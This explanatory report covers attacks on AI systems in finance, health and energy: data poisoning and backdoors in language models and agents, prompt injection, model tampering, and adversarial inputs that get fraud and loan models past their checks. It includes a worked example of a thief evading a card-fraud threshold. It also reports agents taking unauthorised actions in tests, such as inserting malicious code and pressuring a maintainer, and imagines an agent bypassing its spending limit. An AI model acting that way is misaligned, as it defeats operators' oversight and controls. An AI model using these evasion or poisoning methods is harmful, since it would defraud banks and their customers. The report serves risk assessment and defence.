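# Cybersecurity Risks to AI Systems in Critical Sectors and How to Assess Them

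## What is different about an attack on an AI system?

Many essential services now depend on artificial intelligence. Banks use trained models to detect fraudulent payments, hospitals use them to read scans, and energy operators use them to forecast demand. Finance, health care and energy are critical sectors, meaning that their failure would quickly harm many people or the economy. A model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a person wrote. An AI system consists of the trained model, its data, software and connected tools, and the people who use its output.

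An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it produce errors, stop it working or extract information from it. Attackers can corrupt the data the model learns from, change the stored model, craft an input that causes a wrong output, plant instructions in text that a language model will process, or steal the model or its data. Researchers call the study of these methods adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a common vocabulary for the field. NIST writes much of the country's technical guidance on computer security.

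### One fraud model, from data to retraining

A hypothetical bank uses a model to score card payments for fraud. The bank first collects two years of payments. Each record holds the amount, the merchant, the time, the country, some measure of how the payment compares with the customer's habits, and a label of "fraud" or "genuine". The fraud labels come from customers' disputes and investigators' findings, while most of the other payments are labelled genuine because nobody complained about them.

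Next, an algorithm trains the model by scoring the records, comparing the scores with the labels, and adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output, also called weights) to reduce a "loss function", which measures how wrong the scores are. It repeats these steps many times. The bank then tests the model on payments it kept out of training and, if the results are good enough, starts using it. The model gives each new payment a score between 0 and 1. The bank approves payments below 0.7, declines those above 0.95, and sends the rest to an analyst.

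Fraudsters change their habits, so every three months the bank adds the latest payments to the training data and retrains the model. If the model approved a fraudulent payment and the cardholder never noticed, that payment enters the new data as genuine, and the model is trained to repeat its mistake.

An outsider, a supplier and an employee could each interfere at several points in this cycle:

| Stage | Outsider | Supplier | Employee |
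|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Makes payments, or files false disputes, that become training records | Sells the bank tainted data about merchants or devices | Changes the labels on investigated cases |
| Training | Corrupts a public code library that the bank downloads | Delivers a ready-made model with hidden behaviour | Alters the training code or the parameters |
| Deployment | Shapes payments to score low, and sends small ones to learn what passes | Copies or changes the model on the servers it hosts | Copies the model, or moves the 0.7 threshold |
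| Retraining | Feeds undetected fraud back into the data | Ships an altered update | Leaves chosen accounts out of the new data |

The outsider's column is unusual because anyone who holds a card can send inputs to the model and, a few months later, add to its training data. Suppliers have more reach, and they do more of the work in generative AI, which produces text or images. Vassilev and colleagues point out that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application, so one weakness in a widely used model can pass into many products. TechInformed reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its allies have issued guidance on AI supply chains that maps the risks to the NIST vocabulary and leaves general supply-chain security rules in force.

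### Why the software can be sound and the model still fail

Most intruders look for a mistake, such as a missing check in the code, a default password or a server that nobody updated. Once the owner finds the mistake, somebody can usually fix it. The bank's fraud model may contain no such mistake. Its training code correctly reduces the loss on whatever data it receives, so if a criminal has slipped five hundred false records into that data, the model will learn from them as readily as from the rest. The unwanted behaviour is then spread across the model's parameters, among everything else it has learned, so nobody can remove it by rewriting a faulty line of code.

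The bank cannot exclude strangers either, because a fraud model that accepted payments only from people the bank already trusted would serve no purpose. Fraudsters choose the amount, shop and time of a payment, and they can keep trying different choices until one passes. They are limited by the details they don't control, such as the age of a stolen card's account or its owner's spending history, but the details they do control reach the model through ordinary payments.

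Language models are also vulnerable because they receive the operator's instructions and outsiders' text through the same channel, as a single sequence of words. An assistant that summarises customers' letters, for example, could follow instructions written in one of them. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

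Defences for AI systems are also less well proven than those in some other parts of computer security. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, nobody has equivalent proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms. They also report that researchers have begun to publish results showing limits on how effective some common defences can be. Most defences were adopted because they appeared to work in practice, so a new attack can defeat them.

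Attacks on AI systems are also harder to detect. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. They warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and user identities may miss planted instructions or a change in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Investigators may also struggle to reproduce an incident, because an AI system can give different outputs under similar conditions. This is mainly a problem with language models. A typical fraud model returns the same score for the same payment, provided the bank has kept the version that was running at the time.

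AI systems are still vulnerable to older attacks. A thief with a stolen password can copy the model from a server as easily as a spreadsheet. Vassilev and colleagues leave such cases to existing classifications of cyberattacks, which is reasonable for a vocabulary of machine-learning attacks, but the bank has to defend against both kinds.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and access

The NIST taxonomy classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It groups the goals under the traditional computer security categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability, though each means something slightly different for a model.

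Confidentiality covers secret details of the model, such as its parameters, and the records in its training data. Vassilev and colleagues classify both under "privacy", as machine-learning researchers usually do, but the term can mislead a security officer who expects it to concern only people. Even if encryption protects the bank's data perfectly during training, the finished model's answers can reveal some of it, for instance by showing that a given person's record was included.

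An attack on integrity makes the system work against its purpose by producing the output the attacker wants, such as an approval for a stolen card. An ordinary file has integrity if nobody has altered it, which the owner can check by comparing digital fingerprints. The fraud model can pass that check and still suffer an integrity attack, because the attacker changes only the payment and not the model.

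Availability means that other users have timely and reliable access to the system. An attacker can send queries that consume unusual amounts of computing power, or corrupt the training data until the model is too inaccurate to use. In card payments, where a shop is waiting for an answer at the till, a slow model is nearly as bad as one that has stopped working. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add "misuse enablement" to the attacker's goals, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on a model so that it produces harmful material.

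Attacks on AI systems differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and may see only its answers, much like a cardholder who learns that a payment went through. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data. Few criminals start with that much knowledge, but testers assume it to see how the system performs in the worst case, including against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. "Gray-box" attacks lie between the two. For example, the attacker might be a former employee who remembers which payment details the model uses but has no copy of its parameters.

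An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge. It can include the training records, their labels, the parameters, the source code, the inputs to the working model, or just the ability to send queries and read answers. For generative systems, it can also include the documents and web pages the model uses while running. Some attacks need more than one kind of access. A backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains the attacker's chosen trigger, usually requires the attacker to influence both the training data and a later input. An ordinary customer of the invented bank can do both, because the bank retrains on customers' payments.

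### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and acts that nobody ordered

People use the phrase "AI attack" for very different events. Suppose a company lets an agent (a language model that can act through tools) pay its invoices, and money goes to the wrong account. If an invoice contained hidden text telling the agent to change the account number, somebody attacked an AI system. This is prompt injection, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. If a criminal used a language model to write a convincing email to a human clerk, who then made the payment, the attack used AI but did not involve the company's own AI. If the agent bypassed a spending limit by itself because the limit kept it from finishing its task, there was no attack.

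ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) reports that US agencies warned in August 2026 of intruders using AI-generated scripts to probe Siemens S7 controllers, small computers that run industrial machinery. The recommended measures, such as installing updates and keeping the controllers off the internet, were familiar, but they would do little for a bank whose model has learned from false records.

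AI agents can attempt harmful acts without an attacker. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026, advanced agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure is not a failure rate for products on sale.

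Official categories divide AI incidents in different ways. At NIST's May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*. The first, "AI under attack", covers cases where an adversary compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. The second, "misuse or malfunction", covers cases where the use or failure of AI causes harm in some other way, so it includes both a state's AI-assisted hacking campaign and a chatbot's invented facts. That grouping may suit a body deciding which guidance to write, but a bank needs to separate the two because only the hacking campaign involves an opponent who will adapt. NIST is now considering a similar division for its main guide to incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response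 Road Map*.

A narrower definition followed on 16 October 2026, when NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the document uses "SI", for "super intelligence", because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or keep it under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. The National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident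 practices* both report this definition.

The agencies therefore treat an action caused by prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed, even though the instruction came from an attacker. In the invoice example, the hidden text causes a cybersecurity incident, while the agent's evasion of its spending limit causes a control incident, even if both transfer the same sum by the same route.

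In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot for businesses that use agents. He has a commercial interest in the issue, and his complaint is only partly right, since Raunak and Cihon cover prompt injection separately, as their first example of AI under attack. But the October definition depends on what caused an action, and a company that has just discovered money missing won't yet know the cause. It has to preserve the evidence and stop the agent before it can tell which category applies. A company that had prepared only for control incidents would be badly placed if the cause turned out to be prompt injection through text in an invoice.

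### The basic terms of risk assessment

Vassilev and colleagues describe risk as a measure of how far a possible event threatens something and how severe the outcome would be. Risk assessors break this down into assets, threats and vulnerabilities. An asset is anything worth protecting. At the invented bank, the assets are the fraud model, the customer records behind it and the money it protects. A threat is a person or event that could harm an asset, such as a criminal group with forty accounts at the bank. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the threat succeed, such as the bank's practice of treating every undisputed payment as an example of an honest one.

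A threat scenario combines these to state who attacks, what access they have, what method they use and what the consequence is. For example, the group might use its forty accounts to make small, undisputed payments in an odd pattern for a year, which would train the model to treat the pattern as safe, and then spend from stolen cards in the same pattern. Likelihood is the chance that this happens within a given period, and impact is the harm if it does.

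Suppose the bank puts the likelihood at 10% a year and the impact at £3 million. Multiplying the two gives the inherent risk, the risk before any controls, as an average loss of £300,000 a year. A control is a measure that makes an attack less likely, less harmful or easier to detect. The bank cannot remove the vulnerability altogether, because a fraud model that stopped learning from customers' payments would soon be out of date. But it can limit how many training records come from any cluster of linked accounts, and it can cap the losses the model may approve in a day. If these controls cut the likelihood to 4% and the impact to £1 million, the remaining risk, called the residual risk, averages £40,000 a year.

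In any one year, though, the bank will probably lose nothing to this scheme, and in a bad year it will lose about a million. Whether that is acceptable depends on the bank and on what else could go wrong at the same time. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk because it varies too much from one use to another.

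## How can an attacker corrupt what a model learns?

Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The criminal group with forty accounts can do this without breaking into the invented bank, because the bank itself adds the group's payments to its training data. An attacker who can reach the finished model can also change its parameters, code or settings directly, which is called model tampering.

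### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Mathematically, poisoning has two levels. Let C be the bank's clean records, P the records the attacker adds, and θ the model's parameters. The bank trains on everything it has, so its final parameters depend on P:

θ(P) = the θ that minimises L(θ, C ∪ P)

Here L is the loss function, and C ∪ P means the two sets of records together. The attacker chooses P before training but judges it by the trained model:

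Choose P, with at most k records, to maximise G(θ(P))

G measures how useful the trained model is to the attacker. For the forty accounts, it could be the share of stolen-card payments that the new model approves. k is the attacker's budget. At a bank, the attacker is also limited because every record in P has to be a payment that somebody really made.

Solving this exactly is hard because each candidate for P leads to a different trained model. The attacker would have to repeat the bank's training many times, using data that only the bank holds. Instead, an attacker can practise on a substitute model, or skip the calculation and repeat an association in the training data until the model learns it. Many attacks on language models use the second, cruder method.

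An attacker who wants to lower a model's accuracy in general sets G to the model's error on ordinary inputs. A common method is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the records' labels but not the records themselves. According to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate mail makes a filter much worse at detecting spam. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports an attack on an insurance fraud model that cut its accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%, and the share of frauds it caught from 88% to 47%. An insurer would see such a drop if it tested the new version on reliable records before putting it into use.

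In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to misjudge one merchant, account or type of claim and to treat everything else as before. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes one method, in which the attacker crafts training examples that the model represents internally in almost the same way as the target, so that the model gives the target the same label as those examples. Targeted attacks are harder to detect because they affect so few cases that average accuracy barely changes.

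An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to give the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present, such as an unusual payment reference, and to behave normally otherwise. A bank's own test data will almost certainly not contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass every test.

### A share of the data, or a number of records?

Researchers have usually measured the strength of a poisoning attack by the share of the training data that the attacker must control. An attack that needs 1% of the data requires 10,000 records in a dataset of a million, and it gets harder as the dataset grows. But if an attack needs a fixed number of records, such as 250 (0.025% of a million), a bigger dataset makes it no harder and gives the attacker more places to insert them.

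Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the success of an attack on a language model depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, so larger models received more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document contained a short piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, and was meant to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appears.

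A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. In those tests, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the backdoor.

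Gibberish is easy to learn, however, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behavior and included the later stages. They poisoned the web text for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train each model into an agent that writes commands for a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

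With 250 documents, the attack failed at all three agent sizes. With about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the training text, the largest agent produced the command in about half of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The trigger in that test was a folder name containing a particular company's name, which could easily occur in a user's own request. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to plant, the 32-attempt rate was only 10.5%.

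The number of poisoned documents alone doesn't explain these results. With the rare string, 50,000 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. This pattern may be chance, because each figure comes from a single training run. In another of the tests, three runs with the same set-up ranged from 24% to 84%. Most likely, the number of documents an attacker needs depends heavily on the behaviour they want to cause. Planting 250 documents in the original training text is enough to make a model produce gibberish, but nobody has shown that it can make an agent run a thief's program.

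Later training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the strongest backdoor had a success rate of 92.0% after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate in two coding agents from 100% to 40% and 49%. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), the success rate of an attack on models that write out their reasoning fell only from 81% to 80%. A hospital or bank that fine-tunes a supplier's model on its own clean records may therefore weaken a backdoor, but it shouldn't assume the backdoor is gone.

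Under some conditions, adding clean training data makes an attack more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier with 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each carrying a white patch and the false label "7". The classifier then read other digits with a patch as 7 in 9.8% of cases. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. In the first dataset, every 0 to 4 had a patch and the label 7, so the classifier could link the label to either the digit's shape or the patch. The clean pictures had the same shapes but different labels, which made the patch the better predictor of 7. In a language model, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect alone, but with 100,000 clean examples added, the backdoor worked on 72% of prompts containing the trigger.

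This casts doubt on a common piece of advice. NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. That may still work in many cases, because the effect Clarke and colleagues found requires clean examples that closely resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger. But a bank's ordinary payments might fit that description. The experiments also show that an auditor who tests a suspect batch of data by itself can wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

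For attacks that aim only to make a language model worse, the share of poisoned text does matter. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that training on corrupted text worsened models' predictions of clean text by an amount roughly proportional to εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and the exponent a varies with the model's size and the length of training. A few hundred poisoned documents would make no visible difference on this measure.

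These numbers don't apply to the bank's fraud model, which learns from rows of amounts, times and merchants, is far smaller than a language model, and may use a different kind of algorithm. For such a model, much depends on how many of the records in one part of the data come from the attacker. Suppose the bank's million records include 400 payments in a certain odd pattern, and 392 of those were fraudulent. A well-fitted model will score a new payment in this pattern at about 392/400, or 0.98, and the bank will decline it. Over a year, each of the forty accounts then makes 25 undisputed payments in the same pattern, adding 1,000 records labelled "genuine". The fraud rate in the pattern drops to 392/1,400, or 0.28, and the bank starts approving these payments. The group supplied only 0.1% of all the records, but about 71% of those in the pattern.

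### Getting false text into a language model's data

Developers of language models collect much of their text from the web, so an attacker has to place documents where the collectors will find them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) introduced two ways to do this and explored them on ten popular datasets. At the time, they knew of no real attack on such a dataset.

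A "split-view" attack exploits datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put new content at the old address, so later users download something the curator never saw. NSA, CISA and FBI estimate that about $1,000 often buys enough control of a dataset to poison it effectively, and that in some cases $60 is enough. A "frontrunning" attack exploits the known times at which Wikipedia saves copies of its pages. The attacker edits a page shortly before it is copied, and volunteers correct it too late. The agencies cite an estimate that an attacker could change as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

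Both attacks have fairly simple countermeasures. The curator of a list can publish a digital fingerprint of each item, and users can discard any download that doesn't match. Wikipedia can copy its pages in random order, or hold back recent edits until somebody has reviewed them. But reviewers can overlook a subtle edit, and most crawled pages have no trusted original to compare them with. The agencies advise organisations not to use such data for now if they cannot check it properly.

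Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, extended the threat to public discussion pages, where outsiders can post text on sites they don't own. Developers clean and filter web data before training, so a poisoned post may never reach a model. Graf and colleagues developed a method for estimating how much planted text gets through, and concluded that poisoning a model this way is feasible. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents counts only those already in the training data, so an attacker may need to post more than that.

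False training text can do harm without any trigger, because the poisoned model could mislead anyone who asks about the affected subject. Alber and colleagues reported a simulated attack on medical language models in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, and even a small amount led to models that could endanger patients, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team did the work, blamed language models' heavy reliance on unverified data, according to NYU Langone. The finding applies to models that learn medicine from web text, not to a model that learned to read scans from a hospital's own archive.

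### Routes into the bank's fraud model

Customers' payments are the easiest way for an attacker to corrupt the invented bank's training data. The bank can keep provenance records, which show where each training record came from and who has changed it since. The bank's limit on records from linked accounts works only if it can detect the links, and a patient group of attackers will give its accounts separate names, phone numbers and addresses. NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend filtering out records that look unlike the rest. A strict filter deletes records of new kinds of fraud and of unusual but honest customers, which are the examples most needed to train the model, but a loose filter lets through payments that the attacker has made to look ordinary.

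A bank that uses customer disputes to label payments as fraudulent or genuine can train its model on false labels. A fraudster who owns both the card and the shop has no reason to dispute a payment, so the bank records it as genuine. A dishonest merchant could also pay people to dispute their purchases from a rival, until the model treats the rival's customers as suspicious. The bank can give more weight to labels that an investigator has confirmed, but investigations are slow and expensive, and the model learns nothing about the latest frauds until they are finished.

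The model's decisions also shape its next training set. When it declines a payment, for example, the bank may never find out whether the customer was honest. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, includes attacks that use repeated retraining to shift a credit or fraud model's decisions little by little. One defence is to investigate a random sample of payments whatever their score, keep them out of the training data, and test each new version of the model on them. The test would catch a general loss of accuracy, but if one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a sample of 5,000 will contain only about five frauds, and probably none in the forty accounts' pattern.

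Monitoring has a similar gap. Any model gradually becomes less accurate as customers' habits change, which engineers call drift. NSA, CISA and FBI suggest that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. That rule may help against a clumsy attacker, but the forty accounts spread their payments over a year, so a bank that followed it would probably mistake the attack for drift.

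Federated learning lets banks train a model together without showing each other their customers' records. Each bank trains on its own data and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a coordinator, which averages them. If one of ten banks is compromised, it can send a change ten times the size the attacker wants, and the average will move by the full intended amount. To limit this, the coordinator can cap the size of each contribution or use the median instead of the average. But honest banks have different customers and send different changes, so an unusual contribution is not necessarily malicious, and Zeng and colleagues list attacks that imitate the statistics of honest contributions. Privacy also makes malicious contributions harder to detect, because nobody outside a bank can inspect the records behind its contribution. If the banks also encrypt their contributions, as some schemes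 do, the coordinator sees only the total.

A supplier of purchased data, such as ratings of merchants or devices, can digitally sign each delivery so that the bank can check who sent the file and whether it was changed on the way. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend keeping a signed log of every later change and stopping training if the check fails. But false ratings will still arrive with a valid signature if the supplier collected them or one of its employees wrote them. Comparing a sample with a second supplier's data helps, provided the two suppliers didn't buy from the same place.

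### Tampering with a finished model

An attacker who can alter the finished model doesn't need to influence training. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers planted false biomedical facts in a language model by changing 1.1% of its weights. The model then repeated them. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model performed about as well as before on other biomedical tasks. At the invented bank, an employee with access to the stored model, or the company that hosts it, could try something similar. Raising the fraud threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 would be simpler, because it requires no knowledge of machine learning.

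Many organisations start from a model that someone else trained. Large models are expensive to train, so researchers share them, and *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that clinical researchers often use such models to summarise notes or extract information from patients' records. Any backdoor from the original training may come with the model. Some older file formats can also run program code when a user opens the file, so a fake model can install ordinary malware. Newer formats that store only numbers remove that danger, but the numbers can still contain a backdoor.

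Signing a model protects it against changes after release. The developer signs the file, and the bank checks the signature each time it loads the model. This would expose alterations by an employee or a host unless they could also sign files or switch off the check. The check can't detect tampering that happened before the model was signed, so NSA, CISA and FBI want developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. Because this covers only known compromised data, a developer can sign the statement in good faith after missing 250 compromised documents among hundreds of millions. The buyer's tests may miss the problem too. On general benchmarks, the largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained scored 58.5% on average, against 58.3% for the clean one.

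Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent may do than to guarantee clean data. An agent that can run only approved commands, or needs a person's consent for risky ones, can do less damage even if it has a working backdoor. The bank similarly caps the losses its fraud model may approve in a day.

If the bank discovers poisoning, it can go back to an earlier version of the model, provided it has kept the old versions and their training data and knows when the attack began. A scheme that runs for a year affects four quarterly versions, so the last clean model is at least a year old and was not trained on the frauds that have appeared since. The bank could get an up-to-date model by removing the forty accounts' records and retraining on the rest, but it would have to find all forty first.

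## How can altered inputs make a trained model decide wrongly?

An adversarial input is an input altered so that a trained model gives the wrong output. At the invented bank, a thief could alter a fraudulent payment so that it scores below the threshold of 0.7 and goes through. This can be faster than changing what the model has learned, which took the criminals with forty accounts a year.

### The cheapest change that works

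Let x be the record that the attacker would submit without any disguise, s(x) the model's score for it, and F(x) the set of records that the attacker could really submit instead. Let c(x, x′) be the cost of replacing x with x′. The attacker's problem is then:

Choose x′ from F(x) to minimise c(x, x′), subject to s(x′) < 0.7

In research on images, c is usually the distance between two pictures, and F(x) contains every picture within a small distance ε of the original, on the assumption that a person would see no difference. Defining F(x) for financial records takes more rules. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses four kinds of constraint: some fields never change, numbers stay within bounds, each field keeps its type (a count of payments is a whole number), and some fields depend on others (a loan's monthly instalment depends on its amount, term and interest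 rate).

Suppose the bank's model used only four features and added them up:

s = 0.05A + 0.30M + 0.15N + 0.20Y

| Feature | Weight | Can the payer change it? |
|---|---|---|
| A, the amount in hundreds of pounds | 0.05 | Yes |
| M, the shop's risk rating, from 0 to 1 | 0.30 | Only by choosing another shop |
| N, payments on the card in the previous 24 hours | 0.15 | Each payment raises it, and only waiting lowers it |
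| Y, 1 if the account is less than a year old, otherwise 0 | 0.20 | No |

A thief has stolen a card from a new account and wants £800 of gift cards from a shop rated 0.9. Gift cards resell for 80% of their price. The payment scores 0.40 + 0.27 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.87, so it goes to an analyst, who refuses it. The thief has other options, including clothes from a shop rated 0.3, which resell for half their price:

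| Purchase | Score | Decision | Resale value |
|---|---|---|---|
| £800 of gift cards | 0.87 | Refused | £0 |
| Four payments of £200 for gift cards | 0.57, then 0.72 | First approved, second refused | £160 |
| £450 of gift cards | 0.695 | Approved | £360 |
| £800 of clothes | 0.69 | Approved | £400 |
| £450 of gift cards, then £150 more | 0.695 each | Both approved | £480 |

Splitting the purchase lowers A but raises N, which is why four equal payments fail and two unequal ones succeed. Even with the disguise, the thief ends up with £480 instead of £640. An attack program that ignored the constraints would find easier answers, such as setting Y to 0, for a score of 0.67, or N to −2, for a score of 0.57. But no thief can make an account older or make a negative number of payments.

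### Full knowledge, queries and substitutes

An attacker with full knowledge of a model can calculate its gradient, which gives the change in the score for a small change in each feature. In the four-feature example, the gradient is the list of weights. In a neural network, a model built from many layers of simple calculations, the gradient differs from one record to the next. The attacker calculates it, moves the record a small step in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats. In a standard method called projected gradient descent, the attacker also brings the record back within the permitted distance of the original after each step. Simonetto and colleagues' version also penalises broken constraints and recalculates the dependent fields, so a change to a loan's amount would change the instalment too.

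An attacker who can only query a model has to learn from its outputs. One method starts with an input the model accepts and moves it gradually towards the one the attacker wants, checking at each step that the model still accepts it. Another estimates the gradient by submitting two nearly identical records and comparing their scores, but a cardholder doesn't see scores, only "approved" or "declined". A genetic search keeps a collection of altered records, combines the most promising ones, and discards the rest. It needs no gradient, so it also works on decision trees, which sort records through a series of yes-or-no questions.

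An attacker who cannot send many queries to the target model can practise on a substitute trained on similar data. This often works because models trained on similar examples tend to draw similar boundaries between fraudulent and genuine payments. Zeng and colleagues' survey describes a test on European card payments in which attackers altered records to fool a simple model that adds up weighted features. The model's recall, the share of frauds it caught, fell from 92% to 56%. The same alterations were 94% as effective against a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. But the features in that dataset are mathematical combinations of the original payment details, and the test changed them directly. A thief would have to find a purchase that produced the same changes.

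### Why results on images don't carry over

Image models are vulnerable partly because images have so many pixels. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, with an average size of 0.01, and adds the results. If an attacker changes each pixel by 0.01 and every change pushes the total in the same direction, the total shifts by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which may be enough to reverse the decision. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by only about 0.01. The same applies to medical scans, but an attacker has to alter the file between the scanner and the model, which few patients could do.

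A payment has far fewer features, so tiny changes don't add up to much and the thief has to make larger ones. But the thief may not need to hide them. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, point out that investigators see only the few payments that a fraud system flags. If the system approves a strange payment, nobody looks at it. But where an officer reads loan applications, an attacker has reason to avoid changing the fields that officers usually check.

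Querying the model is also riskier in card fraud. Someone attacking an image model can try thousands of pictures before using one, but every query to a bank's fraud model is a real payment, and the thief may lose use of the card if one is refused. Lunghi and colleagues add that fraud models use the past payments of both the card and the shop, which a thief who has only copied a card cannot see.

### Experiments on loans and card payments

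Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, adapted three query-based image attacks to a public set of 1,000 German loan applications. They tried to turn 82 correct rejections by a decision-tree model into approvals. At first every attempt failed, because the attacks stopped once the risk score fell below 0.5, while the model rejected anything above 0.192. With the right threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time, but one of them produced impossible values in 87% of the changed fields. The success rate stayed at 100% when the researchers required realistic values and barred changes to four fields, including age and credit history. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's current account cut the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127.

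The team, which worked at Sony, also attacked a fraud detection system in real use, but kept its details secret. They used a substitute model to prepare 44 altered frauds, then submitted them to the real system. It gave 35 of them lower scores than the originals, but automatically accepted only 6, or 13.6%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%. The gap between 100% and 13.6% is still large enough to show how much an attacker gains from direct access to the target. Even the 13.6% result assumed that the attacker had suitable data for training the substitute.

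Simonetto and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the model. Their main dataset held more than a million loans from the American lender Lending Club, and the models had to identify borrowers who would not repay. The attack combined gradient steps with a slower genetic search, and it could not change fields that the lender controlled. Before the attack, five neural networks correctly flagged between 66% and 70% of the bad loans. Under attack, four flagged less than 8%, including one that flagged none. The fifth still flagged 53.6%, down from 66.4%.

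An earlier gradient attack from the same research group had no effect on any of the five. A lender that tested its model only with the older method would have thought it safe, which is one reason for adaptive testing. The newer attack limits how much a record can change but doesn't account for the expense of each change, so its success rate is little evidence of whether a borrower would find the changes worth making.

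Lunghi and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, a thief with no copy of the model and no training data. They divided a payment's features into those the thief controls, such as the amount; those the thief knows but can't change, such as the card's details; and those the thief can't see, such as past payments. Their program learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. It submitted a payment, received a reward of 1 if the payment passed and 0 if it didn't, and adjusted its next choices accordingly.

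On simulated payments with both the card's and the shop's history hidden, the program succeeded against a neural network in an average of 80% of its first 300 attempts and 97% of 4,000. Against a random forest, the averages were only 24% and 28%, and that model already missed 18% of ordinary frauds. If the thief lost a card with each refusal, the first 300 attempts would use up 60 cards against the neural network and 228 against the random forest.

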